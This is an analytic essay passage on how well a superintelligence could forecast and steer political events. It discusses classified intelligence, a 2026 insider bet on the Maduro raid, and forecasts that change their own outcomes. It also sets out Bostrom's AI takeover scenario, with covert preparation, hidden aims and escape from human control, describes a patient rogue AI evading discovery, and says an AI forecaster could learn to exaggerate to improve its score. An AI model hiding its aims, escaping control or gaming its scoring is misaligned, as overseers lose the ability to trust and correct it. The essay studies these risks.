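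*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* reports average scores of 0.15 for the project and 0.23 for the analysts' market. These are probably on the older 0-to-2 scale, so they equal about 0.075 and 0.115 on the usual 0-to-1 scale.

The often-quoted figure of 30% is older than the study. David Ignatius wrote in the Washington Post on 1 November 2013 that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepts. When his column appeared, fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler don't know what data he had seen, but suggest the data might have come from the previous year.

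The project's winning method drew on thousands of ordinary participants and only a few dozen superforecasters. Goldstein and colleagues chose it from about twenty methods after seeing the results, though they said several others were within 2% of it. The scoring may also have favoured the project, because its forecasters were rewarded by the same measure the study used, while traders in the analysts' market were rewarded by a different rule. The study's measure encourages high probabilities on questions that can close early.

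Comparing two prediction markets is a more useful way to judge the value of secrets. The Good Judgment Project's own public market was about as accurate as the analysts' market. The two groups used similar methods, but only the analysts had classified information, and it gave them no clear advantage. This fits a remark quoted by AI Impacts, which puts the project's lead over the analysts at 25% or 30%, about the same as the superforecasters' lead over the project's own market.

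This doesn't show that secrets are useless. Analysts tend to specialise, and someone who follows the Horn of Africa may have been trading on the price of the rouble. The market also had few participants, which makes prices less reliable. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (Mandel, 2019) points out that the traders were volunteers and may have been better forecasters than their colleagues. In experiments, people have trusted information more when told it was secret, so analysts may have given some of their intelligence too much weight.

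The analysts' written reports were harder still to score. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) had readers turn the wording of 41 reports into probabilities, and found the market more accurate than the reports. Mandel objected that the reports' apparent accuracy depended on who was reading. The readers' average Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, and readers who made better forecasts of their own also got better scores from the reports.

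A superintelligence with classified access would have no proper human standard to beat, because there is no well-run aggregate of forecasts by specialists with the same access. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) describe how little use US agencies have made of crowd forecasts, despite the evidence that they work.

### Bets on the capture of Nicolás Maduro

Early on 3 January 2026, US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. The Justice Department alleges that Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US special forces soldier who helped plan and carry out the raid, had bet on it using classified information. He has pleaded not guilty.

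According to the indictment, he became involved in the planning around 8 December and opened a Polymarket account on 26 December. Infobae's *La defensa del exmilitar acusado de apostar con información sobre la detención* (2026) reports that he allegedly placed 13 bets worth about $33,034 between 27 December and the evening before the raid and made a profit of $409,881. The bets covered a US incursion into Venezuela, Maduro's removal and President Trump's use of war powers.

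Judging by these figures, traders on the public market thought the raid was unlikely. A Polymarket share pays at most $1, so the soldier must have held at least 443,000 shares to end up with about $443,000. He can't have paid more than about 7.5 cents each on average, which implies a probability of 7.5%. If someone who knew the plan could rightly give it an 80% chance of going ahead and succeeding, the insider's expected Brier score would be 0.16 and the market's 0.69. The comparison is rough because the soldier bought different contracts on different days, but few gains from better reasoning are nearly as large.

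In October a federal judge refused to dismiss the charges, according to Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026). She left the question of whether the contracts fall under commodities trading law to the trial, which is due to begin on 7 December 2026. The defence also plans to argue that placing a bet didn't disclose classified information.

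The raid and the analysts' market seem to conflict because they involve different kinds of question. For most tournament questions, no secret plan exists that would settle the answer. Secret information helps a forecaster most when a few people have already made a decision, can carry it out themselves and have kept it quiet. This is often true of raids and coups but rarely of elections.

Insiders may also leak what they know by betting. A superintelligence could watch every new account and notice someone spending thousands of dollars on an unlikely event. Suppose such a bet appears in half of the weeks before a secret operation and in 10% of other weeks. Seeing one multiplies the odds of an operation by five, which raises a 2% chance to about 9%. That helps the forecast but leaves it far from certain, because gamblers also make large bets on bad hunches. *Judge In Maduro Raid Case Mulls If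 Other Wagers Relevant* (Brush, 2026) reports that Van Dyke's lawyers want to show that other people also bet on Maduro's capture.

### When an opponent chooses at random

Knowing an opponent perfectly may not be enough to predict his decision if he leaves it to chance. Suppose rebels will attack either the north or the south gate of a city, and the army can defend only one. If the rebels choose the north gate 60% of the time, the army can always guard it and stop 60% of the attacks. If the rebels toss a fair coin instead, the army will stop 50% on average, whichever gate it guards.

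If rebels choose between two targets by tossing a fair coin, a superintelligence that had read all their messages would still predict the target correctly only half the time, with an expected Brier score of 0.25. The result of the toss doesn't depend on the rebels' history or aims, so studying those doesn't help. To do better, the forecaster has to observe the choice or its effects, such as trucks moving north after the toss. If the rebels toss the coin an hour before they attack, no forecast made earlier than that can be expected to beat chance.

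The best predictor does better when one target is worth more than the other. Suppose an undefended palace is worth three times as much to the rebels as an undefended port. The army's best strategy is to guard the palace 75% of the time, and the rebels' best strategy is to attack the port 75% of the time, because the port is usually undefended. A forecaster who always predicts an attack on the port is right 75% of the time.

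People are also bad at choosing at random without a coin. In the early 1950s, the Bell Labs engineers David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon built simple machines that played a guessing game of this kind against people. The machines won somewhat more than half the time by finding patterns in their opponents' choices. A superintelligence would presumably find more patterns, but an opponent who knows this can choose by rolling dice, and then even the most capable forecaster can't guess better than chance.

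Random choice usually hides the details of an event more than the event itself. If an officer draws the date of a coup from the next 30 nights, nobody has better than a 1 in 30 chance of guessing the night before the draw. But someone who knows about the plot can still forecast a coup attempt within the month. Many plotters can't choose a date at random anyway. They may need to act while the president is abroad or before the army transfers a friendly commander, and each such constraint makes the date easier to predict.

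### Forecasts that change the outcome

A public political forecast can change the event it describes. The United States published its warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine partly to deter Putin. If he had called off the invasion because of them, the warnings would have looked like false alarms.

Two papers from 1954 examined whether a public forecast can be accurate when people react to it. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, considered economic forecasts, and Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* considered election forecasts. Both concluded that if the outcome can be predicted privately and changes smoothly with the announced forecast, at least one forecast would come true if published.

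Suppose a forecaster announces a single probability p of a coup, and the real chance after the announcement is R(p). The real chance can't be below 0% or above 100%, so R(p) − p is zero or more when she announces 0% and zero or less when she announces 100%. If R has no jumps, the difference must be zero at some announcement from 0% to 100%, and that announcement is accurate.

For example, suppose the chance of a coup would be 40% if the forecaster announced no risk, but the government takes more precautions the higher the announced probability is, so that R(p) = 0.4(1 − p). Then:

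| Announced chance of a coup | Resulting chance |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 20% | 32% |
| 29% | 29% |
| 40% | 24% |
| 100% | 0% |

Solving p = 0.4(1 − p) gives p = 0.4/1.4, or about 29%, which is the only forecast that would be accurate if announced. To find it, the forecaster has to understand both what the plotters are doing and how the government will respond. A superintelligence could be much better at this than people are.

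The Brier score no longer rewards honesty here, though. The expected score for announcing p is R(p) + p² − 2pR(p), or 0.4 − 1.2p + 1.8p², which is lowest when p is one third, not the honest 29%. Exaggerating the danger slightly makes a coup less likely and the outcome easier to predict. This improves the score only from 0.204 to 0.200, but an AI forecaster trained on outcomes that its own forecasts affect could learn to exaggerate.

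Sometimes no announced forecast can be accurate. Suppose the regime does nothing if the announced chance is 20% or less, which leaves the real chance at 40%. If the announced chance is higher, the regime arrests the suspects and the real chance falls to 5%. Any announcement of 20% or less is then too low, and any higher one is too high, however intelligent the forecaster is. Her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.28 if she announces 20% and 0.07 if she announces 21%, so she scores better by announcing a chance she knows is about four times the real one.

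Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon's result doesn't apply here because the regime's response jumps. Real governments may respond less sharply. If the chance that the regime acts rises steadily from zero at an announced forecast of 15% to certainty at 25%, announcing about 20.6% is accurate. But a forecaster who is even slightly wrong about which forecasts would make the regime act could announce a probability that is far off.

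Forecasts can also make themselves come true. Suppose soldiers desert when they expect others to desert, so that a coup has a 10% chance if the announced probability is below 50% and an 80% chance otherwise. Announcing either 10% or 80% would then be accurate, so calibration doesn't determine which one the forecaster should publish.

### Secret forecasts and rival forecasters

If the forecaster in these examples tells nobody, her forecast prompts no new precautions, so the chance of a coup stays at 40%, and 40% is the right forecast. But a forecast that nobody acts on has little use. If she shows it only to the president and he arrests the plotters, the forecast has changed the outcome, just as a public one would have.

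A conditional forecast avoids this problem. She can tell the president that the chance is 40% if he does nothing and 5% if he makes the arrests. Both numbers can be accurate whatever he decides, even when no single public number would be. But only one of them can be tested, because he will either make the arrests or not.

Secrets are harder to keep when other people have equally good forecasters. If a regime and the plotters both have superintelligent advisers, each side can work out what the other would predict from the same evidence. In the contest over the two gates, each side does best by choosing at random, so further thinking helps neither adviser. A superintelligence could have a large advantage over people who choose predictably, but no advantage over a rival that chooses at random.

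Good forecasters on the government's side would also change which coups happen. The remaining coups would be hard to predict, partly because the government would have stopped the ones it foresaw. Suppose officers begin 20 plots in a decade, and the regime detects 15 in time to stop them. An outside forecaster with the same evidence and skill would be surprised by the five that go ahead, and her record on actual coups would look terrible even though she had understood most of the plots. Gartzke notes that share prices work similarly. They already reflect what traders know, so only surprises move them.

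Equally capable forecasting systems could make some wars less likely. If A could use its system to work out that war would cost B $10, A would offer slightly more than $40, B would accept, and the 30% risk of war would disappear. But B would rather A stayed uncertain, so it would use its own system to hide or fake the evidence. Two equally capable systems with access to different secrets could also still produce opposite forecasts, and their governments might trust those forecasts enough to fight.

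Wars caused by commitment problems wouldn't disappear even if both systems had complete information. They might become more common, because a government that could foresee its decline ten years ahead would have longer to consider attacking first.

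## Whether influencing events requires predicting them

A superintelligence that could influence political events might bring about the outcome it wanted without being able to forecast far ahead. This matters for arguments about catastrophic risk because some writers fear that an AI system could take control from humanity through a long political plan, such as turning governments against one another. If such a plan requires accurate forecasts of coups and elections years ahead, the limits on those forecasts also protect people. Barak and Edelman argue similarly when they doubt that AI could take over by out-planning everyone else.

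Chaos rules out the plan in which an AI takes over by changing one person's tone of voice. But AI Impacts acknowledges that this story circulates by word of mouth and that its researchers hadn't found it in writing, so a published account of a takeover is a fairer test.

### What a takeover plan has to foresee

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known account of how an AI might take control. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would help it do so: improving its own intelligence, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Strategizing means achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation.

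Bostrom's scenario has four phases. The right-hand column adds what the AI would have to foresee in each:

| Phase | What happens | What the AI has to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-criticality | Researchers build an AI that increasingly helps to improve itself | No political event |
| Recursive self-improvement | The AI takes over most of that work and becomes far more capable | Which changes to itself will work |
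| Covert preparation | It makes a long-term plan, hides its aims and escapes human control if necessary | Whether the people watching it will become suspicious |
| Overt implementation | It carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition | Whether anyone can still stop it |

None of this requires knowing when a particular government will fall. The hardest forecasts come during covert preparation, when the AI has to predict how a few people will behave. It deals with them every day and can watch how they react, but a single mistake could still end the plan because they might shut the AI down.

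Bostrom calls the AI's plan "robust" in a passage quoted in the blog summary *Superintelligence* (2020). A robust plan works in many possible futures, so the planner doesn't need to know which one will happen. But calling a plan robust doesn't show that one exists. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects that a large gain in intelligence needn't bring an equally large gain in power. He notes that brains grew much more before humans appeared than afterwards, without giving our ancestors anything like our control over nature. Davis's objection is a more serious problem for the scenario than the limits of forecasting, since an AI that foresaw everything would still need some means of acting.

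IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* describes a more patient AI, which would plan over longer periods than people normally consider. It could wait for an opportunity without having to predict when one would come. But it would have to stay in operation and escape notice in the meantime. With a 5% risk of discovery or replacement each year, it would have only a 21% chance of lasting 30 years.

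### Plans that don't depend on a forecast

Critics of the chaos argument reply that people have always made plans in a world they can't predict. Builders put roofs on houses because they can't know when it will rain. If unpredictability made planning futile, they add, people couldn't have travelled to the Moon. This reply is fair, but it doesn't show how much better than people a superintelligence would plan.

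The critics expect a capable planner to avoid steps that depend on unpredictable events, adjust its plan as events unfold, and keep several options open. For example, a planner that wanted the president of country X out of office would build relationships with military officers, judges and the president's rivals in his own party, then wait to see which of them offered an opportunity, rather than rely entirely on a mutiny in March.

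Suppose a plan needs five independent events to happen in turn, and the planner rightly forecasts each at 80%. The whole plan has a 0.8⁵, or 33%, chance of success. If the planner can try once more whenever a step fails, each step has a 1 − 0.2², or 96%, chance, and the plan has a 0.96⁵, or 82%, chance. Other assumptions give these results:

| Chance that each attempt works | What happens after a failure | Chance that the whole plan works |
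|---|---|---|
| 80% | The plan ends | 33% |
| 90% | The plan ends | 59% |
| 80% | One retry | 82% |
| 80% | Two retries | 96% |
| 80% | One retry, but half of first failures end the plan | 53% |

Being able to retry each step once helps more than finding steps that are 90% likely to work. Having several independent plans also helps. If three plans each have a 33% chance of success, there is a 70% chance that at least one will succeed.

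The last row of the table is closer to a secret plot, because a failed attempt may expose the plotters. A second attempt may also fail for the same reason as the first. A general who refuses to join a coup on Monday will probably refuse on Tuesday, and by then he may have told the president.

Expert pinball players, for example, can't foresee a dozen bounces, so they try to keep the ball where the flippers can reach it. AI Impacts accepts that an AI could outplay people by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the board.

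Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares note that people can't predict the moves of Stockfish, a leading chess program, but can easily predict that it will beat them (*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). Stockfish doesn't need to predict a human opponent's next move either, because it searches for moves that hold up against the best replies. But chess players see the whole board and can't change the rules, whereas a president who is losing an election can postpone it.

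Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares conflate prediction with steering. A weather model that can carry out experiments will forecast better than one that can't, but it still won't control the weather. That is right. Influence is also possible without long-range prediction, since a government that can forecast only a week ahead may still change a great deal.

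### How to hold a chaotic system on course

The physicist Freeman Dyson thought chaos ruled out control as well as prediction. According to *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, he argued in his 1985 Gifford Lectures that small disturbances to a chaotic system lead only to other chaotic motions. He thought the mathematician John von Neumann was wrong to believe that small pushes in the right places could make every unstable motion stable.

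Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, showed that small, well-timed pushes can turn chaotic motion into regular motion. A chaotic system never settles down, but it keeps passing close to regular paths that it would follow forever if it landed on one exactly. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) explains that there are typically infinitely many of these paths and that all of them are unstable, so the system soon drifts away. The controller chooses one path and waits until the system comes near it. It then uses a local model, which describes how the system behaves close to that path, to calculate a small push back towards it. It keeps measuring and correcting for as long as the system needs to stay there.

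For example, one simple rule replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x) at each step. From most starting points, the numbers jump around chaotically. If x is exactly 0.75, it stays there, because 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 is 0.75. But a small error roughly doubles at every step, so 0.751 becomes 0.748, then 0.754, and after about eight steps the numbers are jumping around too.

Suppose a controller can change the 4 to anything from 3.9 to 4.1. If x is 0.755, the next number would normally be 0.740. Raising the 4 to 4.053 makes it 0.7497, and the controller can correct the small remaining error at the next step. The controller can hold x near 0.75 indefinitely without ever forecasting more than one step ahead.

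Changing the 4 by 0.1 can correct an error of only about 0.009, so the controller has to wait for x to come that close to 0.75, which takes about 70 steps on average. If the controller can change the 4 by only 0.01, the wait is about ten times as long. *Existence of Unpredictable Solutions and Chaos* (2016) reports that smaller pushes also mean a longer wait in a closely related system.

Ott and colleagues designed their method to work without the system's equations, because the controller can fit a local model to past measurements. Later the same year, experimenters controlled a real chaotic system this way and switched it between two regular motions at will.

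Chaos can even make a system easier to influence. Small pushes only slightly shift a system that already follows a stable path, according to *Control Principles of Complex Networks*. Similarly, in Kuran's model of uprisings, when ten people's thresholds for protesting are finely balanced, changing one threshold can bring all ten into the street. The same change would do nothing in a country where nobody is close to protesting.

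A planner can also remove the chaos instead of correcting for it. A double pendulum swings chaotically when left alone, but rapidly shaking its pivot can hold it upright without any measurement of its position. A government similarly reduces chaos by paying its soldiers on time and having clear rules of succession. AI Impacts suggests that any intelligent planner will tend to reduce chaos, because a more predictable world is easier to plan for.

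### Which of these conditions hold in politics

To control a system, a planner has to observe it before errors grow too large to correct. If a planner's errors about the politics of country X double every month, they will only double between monthly corrections but will grow about 4,000-fold if the planner waits a year. AI Impacts makes the same point about the weather, which people can partly control by seeding clouds, but only if they adjust their methods every day.

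Political news arrives often enough for many purposes, but some events move too fast. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) studies systems that change as fast as a controller can measure and respond. The controller calculates each push one or more cycles in advance, so it still needs some forecasting. An AI system could read a report of troop movements within seconds, but if it had to persuade a minister to act, a coup might be over before the minister did anything.

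The local model is harder to learn for a government than for a laboratory system. A laboratory system returns to nearly the same state repeatedly, so a controller can learn what each push does there. Governments don't return to the same state in this way. There are fewer than 200 countries, coups are rare, and the causes of instability seem to change over time. A planner could learn much more about actions it can repeat, so this kind of control suits an election campaign better than a coup. A campaign can send two versions of a message to randomly chosen voters, measure which works better, and do it again the next day.

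The planner also needs some way to act. A president can dismiss generals and move troops, while an AI forecaster can only give answers, though these could be very influential if the president follows them. Even then, the method of Ott and colleagues can only hold a system on a path that already exists. By analogy, a planner might keep a shaky coalition together or help break it up, but small pushes wouldn't create a coalition between parties that have no reason to work together.

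The greatest difference between steering people and steering a pendulum is that people resist. A president who learns that somebody is bribing his officers can replace them. He doesn't have to be as intelligent as the planner if he notices quickly and can undo the damage easily. Opponents can also make themselves harder to steer by choosing at random, like the rebels who toss a coin to decide which gate to attack.

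Control of a chaotic system ends soon after the controller stops intervening. If a planner is holding a government together by constantly reassuring its members, anyone who cuts off the planner's access to them can end its influence, even without understanding the plan. This gives some protection against an AI that works by persuasion, but less when the outcome sustains itself. A regime that has arrested its rivals may stay in power without further help, so a planner might need close control for only a few weeks.

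### Forecasting what an action would cause

Even a planner who looks only a week ahead needs a causal forecast, which estimates how much each possible action would change the likelihood of an outcome. A conditional forecast, such as the chance of a coup if the president dismisses the head of the army, isn't enough. Presidents may dismiss army chiefs because they already suspect a plot, so a high rate of coups after dismissals wouldn't show that dismissals cause them.

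Suppose 200 of 1,000 presidents face a plot. Of these, 120 dismiss the army chief, as do 40 of the other 800. The chance of a coup is:

| | Chief dismissed | Chief kept |
|---|---|---|
| Plot under way | 30% | 50% |
| No plot | 2% | 2% |
| All presidents who made this choice | 23% | 6.6% |

Dismissing the army chief lowers the risk of a coup when there is a plot and makes no difference when there isn't. If all 1,000 presidents dismissed their army chiefs, 7.6% would face a coup, compared with 11.6% if none did. The conditional forecasts in the bottom row are accurate, but a planner who relied on them would wrongly advise against dismissal, because coups are more common among the presidents who dismissed their chiefs.

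Astral Codex Ten described a possible solution after Scott Alexander spoke to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). An AI forecaster can split a conditional question into many cases, so that it compares presidents who differ only in what they did. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a team of people but manageable for an AI. The blog post mentions at least one company that tries something like this, but cites no studies of how well it works. The method also needs the right facts. In the example, it fails if the forecaster can't tell which presidents face a plot, and plotters try to hide that.

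AI companies already sell forecasts of this kind. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* directs customers to one tool for forecasting what happens if the world turns out a certain way, and to another for forecasting the effects of choices they control, such as how much to fund a project. That is the right distinction, but offering both tools doesn't show that the forecasts of a choice's effects are accurate.

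These forecasts are hard to score because people can observe only what follows the choice a president actually makes. In the example, presidents keep the army chief 84% of the time, so most forecasts of what would follow a dismissal would never be scored. When a president does dismiss the chief, nobody sees what would have happened if the chief had stayed. Prediction markets must also refund bets whenever the condition isn't met.

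Planners have to answer conditional questions, and in FRI's 2025 test AI forecasters did significantly worse on these than on ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten reports that the systems seemed partly to misunderstand conditional questions. The FRI researchers expected the ability to answer them to improve gradually as models became more capable, not all at once. They wouldn't guess whether AI was now better or worse at it than the average smart person, and hoped to have a better measure within a few months. The 2025 systems are too old to be good evidence about a superintelligence, but their results show that skill on ordinary questions doesn't automatically carry over to conditional ones.

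*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes a way to score both kinds of forecast in Freeciv, the strategy game that researchers can replay with one decision changed. An AI receives a fixed report on the current state of a game and answers questions about its future. The benchmark then continues the game and scores the answers. If dismissing an army chief cut the risk of a coup from 11.6% to 7.6%, playing the game 1,000 times with the dismissal and 1,000 times without it would measure the four-point effect with a typical error of about 1.3 points. The simulation can also produce many examples of rare or disruptive events, which accumulate slowly in real politics.

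Freeciv is much simpler than politics, so a good score there wouldn't show that an AI knows how a real general would respond to dismissal. It could show whether the AI can distinguish the effects of an action from the effects of the circumstances in which people usually take it. Researchers could test the same skill on real actions assigned at random, such as sending observers to only some polling stations, though governments are unlikely to decide at random whether to dismiss the head of the army.
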